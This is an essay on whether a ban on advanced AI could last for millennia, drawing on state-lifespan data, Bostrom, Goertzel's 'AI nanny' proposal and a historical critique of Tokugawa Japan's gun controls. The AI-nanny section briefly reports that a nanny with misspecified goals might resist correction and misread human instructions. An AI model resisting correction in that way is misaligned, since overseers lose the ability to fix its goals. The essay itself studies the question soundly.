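In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They think AI research probably can't be stopped completely, so with enough time somebody would find much more efficient methods, or a rogue group would get round the ban.

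A breakthrough might come from studying existing language models. Researchers who partly understood how these models work could use that knowledge to build more efficient ones long before they understood enough to make them safe. This is a serious problem for a ban that lets people keep current systems, because every copy would be available for study.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained from a ban to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, until some future researchers were careful enough to build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt. They expect genetic engineering to produce significantly smarter humans within decades anyway. They think humanity will eventually either die out or reach a world with smarter beings, and they see a ban as a means of choosing a safer route there.

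They concede that humanity could in theory stay at its present level of ability permanently. They guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would consider it a poor choice even if it did not. They want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

The first half of this answer doesn't justify its flat "no" on whether monitoring can last, because it gives no rate of progress under a ban. If progress were slow enough, or the floor high enough, a ban could last for a very long time. The second half also raises a problem for a permanent ban, because people clever enough to make superintelligence safe would also be clever enough to find cheap ways of building it, and some might not wait for the others to agree. A civilization with such a ban would probably have to restrict human enhancement too, or trust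 that smarter people would keep the ban more faithfully.

### Removing the chips

A stronger remedy is to give up the hardware, so that anyone who broke the ban would first have to rebuild an industry. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a country a decade or more if the coalition dismantled the AI chips and data centres, along with the factories and their suppliers. Others would then have years to respond instead of months. In the earlier probability model, a longer rebuilding time raises the share of breaches that others can reverse.

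Removal also has a long-term advantage because chips wear out. A hidden stock would lose its value over some decades of use, and cheats would then need a factory to replace it. Chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world and depend on suppliers in many countries, so they would be much harder to hide than a room full of processors.

The losses depend on how far back the rollback goes. Removing only specialized AI chips would end most current uses of AI, but people could still assemble clusters from ordinary processors. The draft treaty defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process, first used commercially around 2011, or a finer one. Giving up all of those chips would mean giving up nearly every modern phone and laptop, along with much of the equipment in hospitals, cars and telephone networks.

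Even a rollback to the computers of 2005 would leave a good deal of computing power. A desktop computer of that year could perform roughly 10^10 operations a second, so about three million of them could in principle perform 10^24 operations in a year. Coordinating so many slow machines would be very difficult, but fewer would be needed as algorithms improved. A task takes 10,000 times as long on a device that performs 10^10 operations a second as on one that performs 10^14. If algorithms became six times as efficient every year, they would make up that difference in about five years, but if their efficiency doubled only once a century, it would take about 1,300 years. A rollback would therefore gain little time if research continued at its present speed and a great deal if research almost stopped. It would also help to slow research, because people test new training methods by training models.

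Scher and colleagues chose not to require a rollback. They wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought a milder agreement was more likely to win support. They also warned that such an agreement would become less adequate if governments put it off.

### Restricting what people know

The other strong remedy is to keep people from learning how to build advanced AI. The MIRI draft would do part of this by stopping new research. A permanent ban might also have to remove existing knowledge, including textbooks, published papers and the models themselves, many of which anyone can download.

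States have some experience limiting research. The United States restricts publication of work on nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues cite such rules as a precedent. But building nuclear weapons also requires rare materials, as Joy pointed out. If advanced AI could run on ordinary computers, a cheat would need little more than the design.

Restrictions would also damage other sciences. A method for fitting a model to medical data may work equally well in a language model, and a discovery about how children learn may suggest a better training procedure. A rule covering such discoveries would stop much of computer science and brain research. The draft's estimate that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills may be out of date, since AI has begun to do some of the research. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can automate much of its own development, a treaty would have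 to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Some people who want to delay superintelligence recommend openness. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. As Cotra (2026) describes this in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see any code or result that an AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that an AI researcher could run. Governments would notice dangerous work early and could agree to stop it.

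Openness makes a secret project easier to recognize, because outsiders know what the latest methods look like. It also gives those methods to every potential cheat, so it relies on inspectors finding all the hardware that could run them. That may be a reasonable trade-off for 14 years, though backslashN argues that the Claude figures already cast doubt on it. It looks much worse for a ban meant to last thousands of years, because nobody can take back a published method the way they can dismantle an unsafe data centre.

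## How a ban could outlast its founders

A ban on advanced AI needs an institution that keeps enforcing it after its founders die, and few institutions have lasted even a thousand years.

### What ends institutions

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about lock-in, a state in which some feature of a civilization has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. It begins with four reasons governments have rarely achieved this: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and revolt.

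Outside intervention usually means invasion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. But outsiders can also undermine a state just by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. A country that gave up AI alone would face both dangers. Its neighbours might threaten it, as American warships threatened Japan in 1853, prompting it to rearm. They might also cure diseases that it could not.

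A leader's death gives the successor a chance to change course. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Democracies change more gradually, as new generations of voters replace old ones. Longer lives might help a ban last less than one would expect, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This implies that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

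New technologies can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and people probably became more willing to accept it. Printing helped spread Protestantism. A ban on AI would prevent one such upheaval, but genetic engineering or an invention nobody has thought of could cause another. Some revolts succeed because the army or the police join in or stand aside, and others because the rebels can defeat a loyal army.

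Finnveden and colleagues made this list to show that past instability is weak evidence about the future, since advanced AI could remove each of the causes. That argument doesn't apply to a civilization that has given up advanced AI, so past instability is much stronger evidence about its prospects.

### How long states have lasted

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied 324 states from before 1800 using survival analysis, the method medical statisticians use to work out how the risk of dying changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation, then stayed high but fairly steady, and a few states lasted for millennia. States lasted about 200 years on average, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles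 every six or seven years, so few live beyond 100, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains.

The website Resilience reports that a second database, with 291 polities, gave similar results. But an earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found that an empire was as likely to end at 20 years old as at 200. Both patterns are bad for a ban that depends on one state, because the state's risk of ending never falls towards zero.

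Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states weaken because they damage their environment, become more complex and unequal, and let elites extract too much from everyone else. Droughts and other outside shocks often only trigger a collapse that these weaknesses have made likely. Timothy Lenton, who worked on the study, told the University of Exeter that some societies survived their crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A society doing that may well reconsider its bans, including one on AI.

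The data also make states look shorter-lived than their customs were. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of ruling family as the end of a state, including Rome's change from republic to empire. It leaves out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were unclear, among them the Papal States, which lasted more than 1,100 years.

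A ban on AI could outlast the state that adopted it. Chinese dynasties adopted much of their predecessors' legal codes, and a new government could likewise keep an existing ban. If states last 200 years on average, a ban in one territory would have to survive about 50 changes of state in 10,000 years. If each new state had a 90% chance of keeping it, the ban would have a 59% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each new state would need a 98.6% chance of keeping the ban, or 99.86% if ten separate territories all had to keep it.

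### A world with one government

Conquest would stop being a danger if the whole world had one government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the main features of its world. The definition doesn't specify the kind of agency, so an elected world government or a dictatorship could qualify.

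Having no rivals would not be enough to make a government a singleton. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming states in the Old World. About 70% of the simulated states ended when a growing neighbour annexed them. The other 30% collapsed from within, because more people sought elite positions than there were positions to fill. Very large states had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they did not last correspondingly longer, and the largest empires all collapsed from within. The model assumes that this kind of crisis affects every farming state, so it cannot show that a modern world government would collapse in the same way. It does suggest that removing foreign enemies might not extend a state's life by much.

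Bostrom later gave a reason, independent of AI, to want something close to a singleton. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but the researchers it shut out would wonder why, and some would work out the answer. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would be at least as hard as suppressing the knowledge. Threats of punishment would not be enough either, because a few people would want to destroy a city whatever happened to them afterwards.

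Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half its economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

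Bostrom doubts that giving up technology could solve the problem in general. He uses "technology" so broadly that giving it up would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and if it worked, it would cause the kind of permanent stagnation he counts as an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up particular dangerous lines of work, such as developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. A ban on advanced AI would be much broader than that, though far narrower than an end to invention. Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Halving the number of people who would want mass destruction might reduce the risk from individuals by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half could often still do the damage.

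The remaining options are policing and global governance, and some technologies would require both. If any individual could cause a catastrophe, every state would need to be able to stop almost anyone who tried. A state that refused to monitor its citizens would become a haven for people planning attacks, so a higher authority would have to compel it to do so. If the danger came from states that could gain by striking first, domestic policing would not help. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of this last kind of danger. A ban on advanced AI would depend mostly on governance between states at first. Once a single computer was enough for advanced AI, the ban would also require close policing of individuals.

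Bostrom imagines such policing in a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

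Bostrom acknowledges that the surveillance system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He also warns that a world government could adopt a harmful ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if a government built the system and left it switched off, somebody could later turn it on. Bostrom suggests requiring the consent of several independent bodies before anyone can use it. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

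A world government that enforced the ban could also break it. It would already have the experts and the confiscated chips, and no outside power could stop it.

Surveillance systems also accuse innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, or 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year would accuse about eight million, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. People might tolerate fewer errors in enforcing an AI ban that had so far prevented any disaster.

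*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development may not have to continue. The first point is weaker for AI than for bombs, because someone who builds AI in secret may only want to make money or cure a disease. The second point is stronger, because a civilization that managed to refuse AI might also manage to refuse other dangerous technologies, and would then need less surveillance.

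### Needing AI to forbid AI

The Panopticon relies on AI to interpret its recordings. People could do this instead, but watching one person around the clock takes more than four full-time workers. Even if each worker could follow 50 people at once, the job would occupy about 8% of the population. East Germany lasted 41 years and had one of the largest secret police forces in history for a country of its size, with about one full-time employee for every 180 people, or roughly 0.6% of the population.

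If Finnveden and colleagues are right about how stable advanced AI could make an institution, a civilization that bans advanced AI gives up the best tools for maintaining the ban. How much that matters depends on whether other tools could do the same job.

One job in preserving a ban is remembering exactly what its founders wanted. Writing records only a little of what people think, so nobody can tell what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about dilemmas created by new technologies. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds. If engineers could copy a person's brain into software, a later government could ask the founders themselves about a difficult case. If not, it could ask an AI that had questioned the founders at length and learned how they would want to settle a wide range of cases.

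A ban on AI can be specified in much less detail than a full set of values. Finnveden and colleagues say that an enforcer of a ban on weapons of mass destruction could get some borderline cases wrong as long as it stopped all the serious violations. A civilization without stored minds also has a reason to choose a cruder ban, such as one on all computers, which sacrifices more but leaves fewer borderline cases.

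Preserving the words of the ban is easy. Errors can be corrected by comparing several copies and keeping the letter that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at any given letter, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong at that letter is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%. Computers use more efficient versions of this method, but it also works with books or clay tablets. The Masoretes, Jewish scholars of the early Middle Ages, counted the words and letters of the Hebrew Bible to catch copying mistakes.

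The meaning of a ban can change even if its wording doesn't. The American constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and courts now apply the phrase to punishments that its drafters considered normal. Finnveden and colleagues worry about a similar problem in AI systems, because an AI has to learn about the world to do its work, and what it learns might change its goals. They propose resetting the system by starting fresh copies of the original AI for an important decision. The institution could describe the situation to each copy in a different way and go with the majority.

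Human judges can vote, but nobody can restore them to their original state, and judges who grew up in the same society tend to make the same mistakes. The nearest substitute is education. A simple model of value drift shows how much it could help. Suppose that 80% of people support a ban at first, and that every 25 years a new generation's support moves up or down at random, typically by two percentage points. The chance that support falls below half at some point is about 2% within 1,000 years, 45% within 10,000 and 94% within a million. (These figures are a little optimistic, because they ignore the fact that support cannot go above 100%.)

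If schools taught the original reasons well enough for each generation to undo a tenth of the accumulated change, support would usually stay within about five points of 80%. The chance that it would fall below half within a million years would be around one in a million. An institution therefore does not need perfect members if it can keep bringing them back towards the same starting point. But this result requires that schools never change what they teach and that no war or revolution moves opinion by 30 points at once, and neither condition is likely to hold for 10,000 years.

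An institution could also use AI to carry out its founders' wishes. Officials and soldiers want safety and status for themselves, among other things, whereas designers might be able to build AI systems whose only goals are the institution's. Supervisors could test copies of a system in thousands of simulated emergencies and examine its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Human institutions use oaths, background checks and undercover tests, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that many human regimes are quite stable even though their staff are far from sharing all their aims. But an investigator can offer an inspector a bribe only a few times before the inspector becomes suspicious, and cannot stage a civil war to test the inspector's loyalty.

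A government wanting an army that cannot change sides has no good substitute for AI. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Remote-controlled weapons would let the government manage with fewer soldiers, but people would still have to give the orders and maintain the equipment.

If doctors could stop people from ageing, a ban's founders might stay in office for centuries instead of handing the ban to successors. But Sandberg's estimate suggests that this would add little to a dictator's time in power, and founders who didn't age could still change their minds. A ban on advanced AI could also delay anti-ageing treatment.

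Another advantage of software is that copies in different places can stay identical, so only a worldwide disaster would destroy them all. People can spread out too, but separate communities develop their own customs, and each is another faction that might break the ban.

The paradox is worst for people who want a ban because they think nobody can control advanced AI. To enforce a ban with AI, a civilization would have to solve the alignment problem, that is, make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution without competitors could solve an easier version of this problem, because it would need only roughly human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods. But success would remove much of the reason for the ban, although people might still want to forbid AI far beyond the human level or keep humans in charge of their own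 work.

### The AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building one limited AI to hold back stronger ones. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large number of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its mission, ending disease and scarcity, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

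Goertzel came to this idea because he did not believe states could enforce a ban. He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. He also thought Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would need an AI nanny to enforce it, since government agencies were too slow to keep up with technology.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports the main objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making the nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a more powerful AI safe. Goertzel considers the nanny much easier to make safe, because it would not have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself. He also sees no reason why an AI would become greedy or corrupt as people do. But he admits that specifying its goals precisely is a hard problem without a perfect solution. If its makers got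 the goals wrong, the nanny might resist correction, and it could also misinterpret its instruction to listen to human suggestions. He concedes too that installing it would require either unusual cooperation between governments or its makers seizing power.

The AI nanny is not relinquishment as used here, because it is itself advanced AI. Goertzel's version would pause the development of stronger systems for 200 years, and he considers a permanent limit on technology undesirable. However, a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also discusses a nanny that would hold back superintelligence "eternally". A civilization with an eternal nanny would have given up superintelligence but would depend on a machine more intelligent than any of its people.

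A milder version would use narrow software that can recognize a chip factory in a satellite image or an odd pattern of electricity use, but can do little else. The mildest kind of ban, which lets people keep current systems, would allow this. But violators would keep learning how to avoid detection, so the agency running the software would be under pressure to improve it. After a few centuries, the enforcers might have the most capable AI in the world, and it might be hard to say when it had stopped being narrow.

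### Stability through stagnation

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They think a civilization willing to give up economic growth and technological progress could avoid changes in its values quite easily. This seems to help a civilization without AI, but they are less sure about billions or trillions of years, because a civilization that wanted to outlive the Earth would need new technology to leave it, and might meet aliens.

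Stagnation helps a ban last because old rules become hard to apply when the world changes. In a society where nothing new happens, officials face only cases their predecessors have already decided, so they have little to reinterpret. An institution that feared new ideas could also stop philosophical inquiry. It could become stable in stages, first securing itself for a few decades, then using that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and so on. Finnveden and colleagues add that world government has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence until now is weak evidence that it is impossible.

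But in their account, a stagnant civilization could still have AI officials that do not die and an AI army that does not rebel. They do not say which combination of other technologies might replace these.

Without AI, stagnation would deal with only one of four causes of instability, the effect of new technologies on values. Leaders would still die. Soldiers could still rebel, perhaps more readily in an economy that never grew, because one group could become richer only at the expense of another. Foreign states could still invade unless the whole world stagnated together. The states that Scheffer and colleagues studied are a partial test of this. Technology changed very slowly in most of them by modern standards, yet they lasted only about 200 years on average.

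A way of life can last far longer than a government. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, and our own species lived without farming for most of its history, all without any institution to enforce it. But these people were not refusing something they knew how to make. Hand axes persisted because nobody had a better idea, or because the makers' minds were unlike ours. A civilization that had already invented computers would know that something better was possible.

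The civilization would therefore have to enforce technological stagnation, which would be harder than enforcing a ban on AI. Better seed or a cheaper battery gives its inventor an immediate advantage, and thousands of such improvements are possible in every trade. To protect the ban on AI, the civilization would have to forbid nearly all other inventions too. A group that kept inventing in secret could eventually grow strong enough to overthrow the rest.

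An industrial civilization that stopped inventing would also have to live on the resources it already knew how to use. It could replace coal and oil with its existing solar and nuclear power, but its ores would become poorer, and it could not develop a substitute for one that ran out. It also could not develop new defences against natural disasters. If Ord's estimate is right, such disasters would more likely than not destroy it within a million years.

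Stagnation at a much lower level of technology might last longer. In a farming world without electricity, no state could build AI until somebody had rebuilt industry, so AI would stay absent even if wars and coups brought down governments. Going from the first farms to electronic computers took about 12,000 years, which gives a rough idea of how long the return might take, though it would be much quicker if old books survived. Once people had forgotten what a computer was, they would no longer be choosing to live without AI.

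## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted guns, and some of its restrictions lasted for more than two centuries. A popular account goes further and has become the best-known example of a society giving up a technology it had mastered. It holds that the Japanese adopted the gun in the sixteenth century, abandoned it in the seventeenth and lived without it for more than two hundred years. Historians of Japan have shown that most of this account is wrong. If it were true, it would be a close parallel to a lasting ban on AI, because guns were plainly useful and later generations would have kept up a restraint they had not chosen.

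### Perrin's account

The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords, a Japanese nobleman bought two matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the gunpowder, from Portuguese travellers. Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, Watt (1979) reports that one side could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and that Japan could land 40,000 in Korea about 20 years later. The first figure may be too high, since a history published by the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, counts 3,000 gunners at the battle of Nagashino in 1575.

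Perrin argued that the Japanese then began to give up the gun, mainly because of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. They had spent their lives learning to use the sword and objected that peasants could shoot them after brief training. The government took control of gun making and allowed very little of it. According to the Nippon Foundation, Perrin also thought that the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, that foreigners already considered Japan too strong to invade, and that the Japanese despised Western culture, which they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce.

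Perrin, who had served in the Korean War, offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. In his afterword, he disputed the idea that people will inevitably use any technology they develop. The magazine *Rain* reviewed the book together with one on nuclear war, under the title *Giving Up the Bomb*. A course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) asked students what Japan's example could teach people trying to save themselves from destruction.

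Writers on technology have told stronger versions of the story. Diamond, in *How to Get Rich*, said that Japan "no longer had any guns" by the time American warships arrived. *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post by Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, says that Japan outlawed the gun for a century and counts this among about 40 large bans on technologies in the past thousand years. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* says the shogunate outlawed guns because they made a commoner the equal of a samurai, and Maas lists a 250-year ban among his precedents for restraint in AI. Perrin had not described a ban. A 1979 Kirkus review of his book noted that guns had in effect disappeared without the government ever officially forbidding them.

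### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have criticized Perrin's argument since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports their conclusion that it is not based on historical facts or the archives. Domains, the territories of the regional lords, kept records of village guns, which show that ordinary villagers had many.

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
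|---|---|---|---|
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| The same | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 | The domain's warriors had 200 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | The villages had 955 households |
| The same | 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | In 1633 its lord had to keep 80 ready for war |

Perrin dated the disappearance of guns from 1637. That year, villagers in the south-west began a large uprising in which both sides used firearms. After the shogunate's army had killed most of the rebels, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from those who remained in his territory. A new lord replaced him in 1639 and immediately gave the guns back.

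An order from 1588 helps explain how the legend arose. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who united Japan shortly before the Tokugawa came to power, ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. But officials concentrated on swords, because Hideyoshi chiefly wanted to separate warriors from everyone else. In Kaga province they recorded collecting 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Enomoto found orders from the same period that allowed villagers to keep guns for hunting animals that damaged crops.

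Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people regarded village guns as farm implements. Farmers used them to scare or kill boar and deer, but not to fight one another. Inspectors in Matsumoto recorded 1,040 village guns and confiscated 500. Of the 540 they left, 439 were for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence.

The samurai kept their guns too. In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026) describes how they turned marksmanship into a respectable martial art with its own schools and secret texts. Eight schools produced 72 scrolls on shooting between 1608 and 1621. In 1620 the shogun, the head of the government, added a ritual salvo to the New Year ceremonies, and later shoguns hunted with guns and displayed them in processions. These practices are hard to reconcile with the idea that the warrior class despised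 guns.

Galindo García estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide. Howell points out that such estimates are based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher.

People did show restraint in how they used guns. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Villagers protesting taxes fired guns to signal to one another, and lords generally held their fire because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting their own people. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against protesters who had not used them first.

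Villages controlled their own guns as well. In one case recorded by Enomoto, a village refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted. Tokugawa villages had many guns, yet villagers kept a norm against shooting people for generations. A comparable policy for AI would let people keep powerful systems, so it would not be relinquishment.

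### How the shogunate controlled production

The shogunate itself mainly restricted the making and trading of guns. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorized centre for making guns and gunpowder. Smiths there, in the village of Kunitomo, were already famous for their guns. The shogunate warned them not to travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to the authorities in Edo, now Tokyo, before selling a gun. A magistrate enforced these rules, and from 1632 other magistrates supervised gunpowder and ammunition. In practice, Nagahama did not have a monopoly, because the port of Sakai made many more guns.

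Peace left many gunsmiths without enough work, which gave them a reason to sell guns secretly or move away. The shogunate therefore paid the smiths of Nagahama a stipend whether or not they produced anything. Around 1625 the town had four families of master gunsmiths and 40 families of ordinary gunsmiths, so the shogunate could cheaply keep watch over nearly everyone there who knew the trade.

Other policies made it difficult for lords to use guns against the government. From 1635 lords had to travel regularly to Edo with a retinue suited to their rank and live there part of the time. Their wives and heirs stayed in the city as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money that might have paid for an army. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns entering Edo and hostages trying to leave. The shogunate also expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders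 to an island at Nagasaki, which made it much harder for a lord to buy weapons from abroad.

Like the treaty drafted by MIRI, which would track chips from the factory, this system depended on watching the few places that could make the important hardware. At least one lord evaded it. MLIT, Japan's transport and tourism ministry, reports in *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* (2022) that the lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gun making in secret, then built a hidden gun works in his own territory that produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

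The shogunate could not enforce its rules evenly across more than 200 domains. It generally respected a lord's authority at home as long as he outwardly obeyed and kept order, and lords often only pretended to apply its edicts. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates around Edo to limit guns to licensed hunters, and in 1675 it had to remind them. Its own policy also changed. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended the licensing rules to the whole country as part of a campaign against everyday violence. In the 1720s the shogun Yoshimune, who wanted to revive the government's military character, allowed farmers to use live ammunition more freely, and officials encouraged villages to request as many guns as they needed to protect their crops.

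### Whether policy or peace reduced gun making

Gun production did fall, and this is the best-supported part of Perrin's story. Sakai's smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s. By the Genroku era (1688 to 1704) they were making far fewer, but the number is unclear. Galindo García gives about 500 in one passage and fewer than 50 in another, citing the same historian for both. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715.

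The figures for Nagahama are less useful. Galindo García cites 387 guns for 1625 to 1673 and 284 for 1706 to 1714 as evidence of a decline. If these are totals, yearly output rose from about eight guns to about 32. They may instead be the sizes of regular orders, in which case there was a modest decline.

Historians disagree about why gun making declined. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes a 2013 article in which Astroth argues that the shogunate suppressed gun making, and that the trade did not decline simply because peace had made guns irrelevant. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* mentions both the fall in demand for weapons after the civil wars and the shogunate's restrictions on anyone who made or owned guns without permission.

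The timing suggests that policy, and not just peace, helped end the gun trade. Output peaked in the middle of the century instead of falling soon after the last serious fighting in 1638. It then dropped most sharply in two periods, after the shogunate introduced licensing around Edo and after Tsunayoshi extended it nationwide. The early controls on Nagahama evidently did not stop the trade, because Sakai's output grew more than eightfold in the decades after 1607.

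Peace probably explains much of the fall in military orders, since lords no longer needed thousands of new guns for a war and those they had could last for generations. Farmers, however, wanted more guns to keep animals off fields newly cleared from wild land. The authorities were slow to approve new weapons, and the smiths of Kunitomo could not accept private orders until 1731, or those of Sakai until 1746. Villagers turned to local gunsmiths and to a black market in what officials called "hidden guns". Gunmaking therefore declined less in the country as a whole than in the two old centres.

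Peace better explains the lack of technical progress, because without an enemy to outshoot, nobody had a pressing reason to change. European armies adopted the flintlock, which strikes a spark and needs no burning cord. The Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to Yoshimune in 1721, but in Japan they remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study. Farmers who used guns to scare boar had little use for a better mechanism, and samurai wanted guns that suited their rank. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, adds that Japanese gunners valued individual marksmanship, while European armies came to rely on massed fire.

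### The return to arms

The restraint on using guns began to break down before any foreign fleet arrived. In the early nineteenth century, more people lost their land and some joined armed gangs, which extorted money and food from villages. Between 1805 and 1839 the shogunate repeatedly forbade peasants to practise martial arts, including shooting, and tried to find hidden guns. In 1838 and 1839 its inspectors promised not to punish owners who registered their hidden guns, and found such guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo. Howell describes one village that counted its guns a week before the inspectors came and found 94. When officials recounted, they found six more.

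Howell argues that from the 1840s villagers came to see their guns clearly as weapons. They formed patrols against the gangs. Local authorities had discouraged villagers from using guns against people for two centuries, but now rewarded them for it.

By then, Japan's rulers were worried about foreign guns. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839 to 1842), Japanese specialists began teaching Western gunnery. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853 to demand trade, the shogunate could no longer put off rearming. Hoya reports that the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns of a Dutch design, and that gunnery teachers under contract had 8,000 made in 1861.

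By that time, the design was out of date. American rifles had begun to arrive in 1860, and the shogunate's engineers set out to copy them. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful domain in the south-west, watched a contest between Japanese and Western guns. Several expert marksmen with matchlocks fired at a metal target 200 yards away. They usually missed, and their few hits left only faint marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American rifle hit the target with every shot, and his bullets went halfway through the metal.

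Rearmament also ended the shogunate's control over the lords. The shogunate was too weak and short of money to arm the country by itself, so it had to let the domains buy their own weapons. Satsuma imported about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Chōshū, which like Satsuma had old grievances against the Tokugawa, had already used modern rifles against the shogunate in 1866. The two domains led the forces that defeated the last Tokugawa supporters in the war of 1868 and 1869.

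### Japan and the four conditions

The Tokugawa record is evidence that a single authority without active rivals can control the production of a technology, and that the technology may almost stop improving while nobody needs it to. It isn't an example of giving up a technology, because the shogunate never decided to do without guns and kept its own arsenals throughout.

The Tokugawa regime controlled guns to stay in power, and that motive lasted as long as the regime did. For two centuries it kept guns away from people who might threaten it, but when foreign warships arrived, the same motive led it to acquire as many guns as possible. Rulers who banned AI to protect their position could lift the ban just as quickly.

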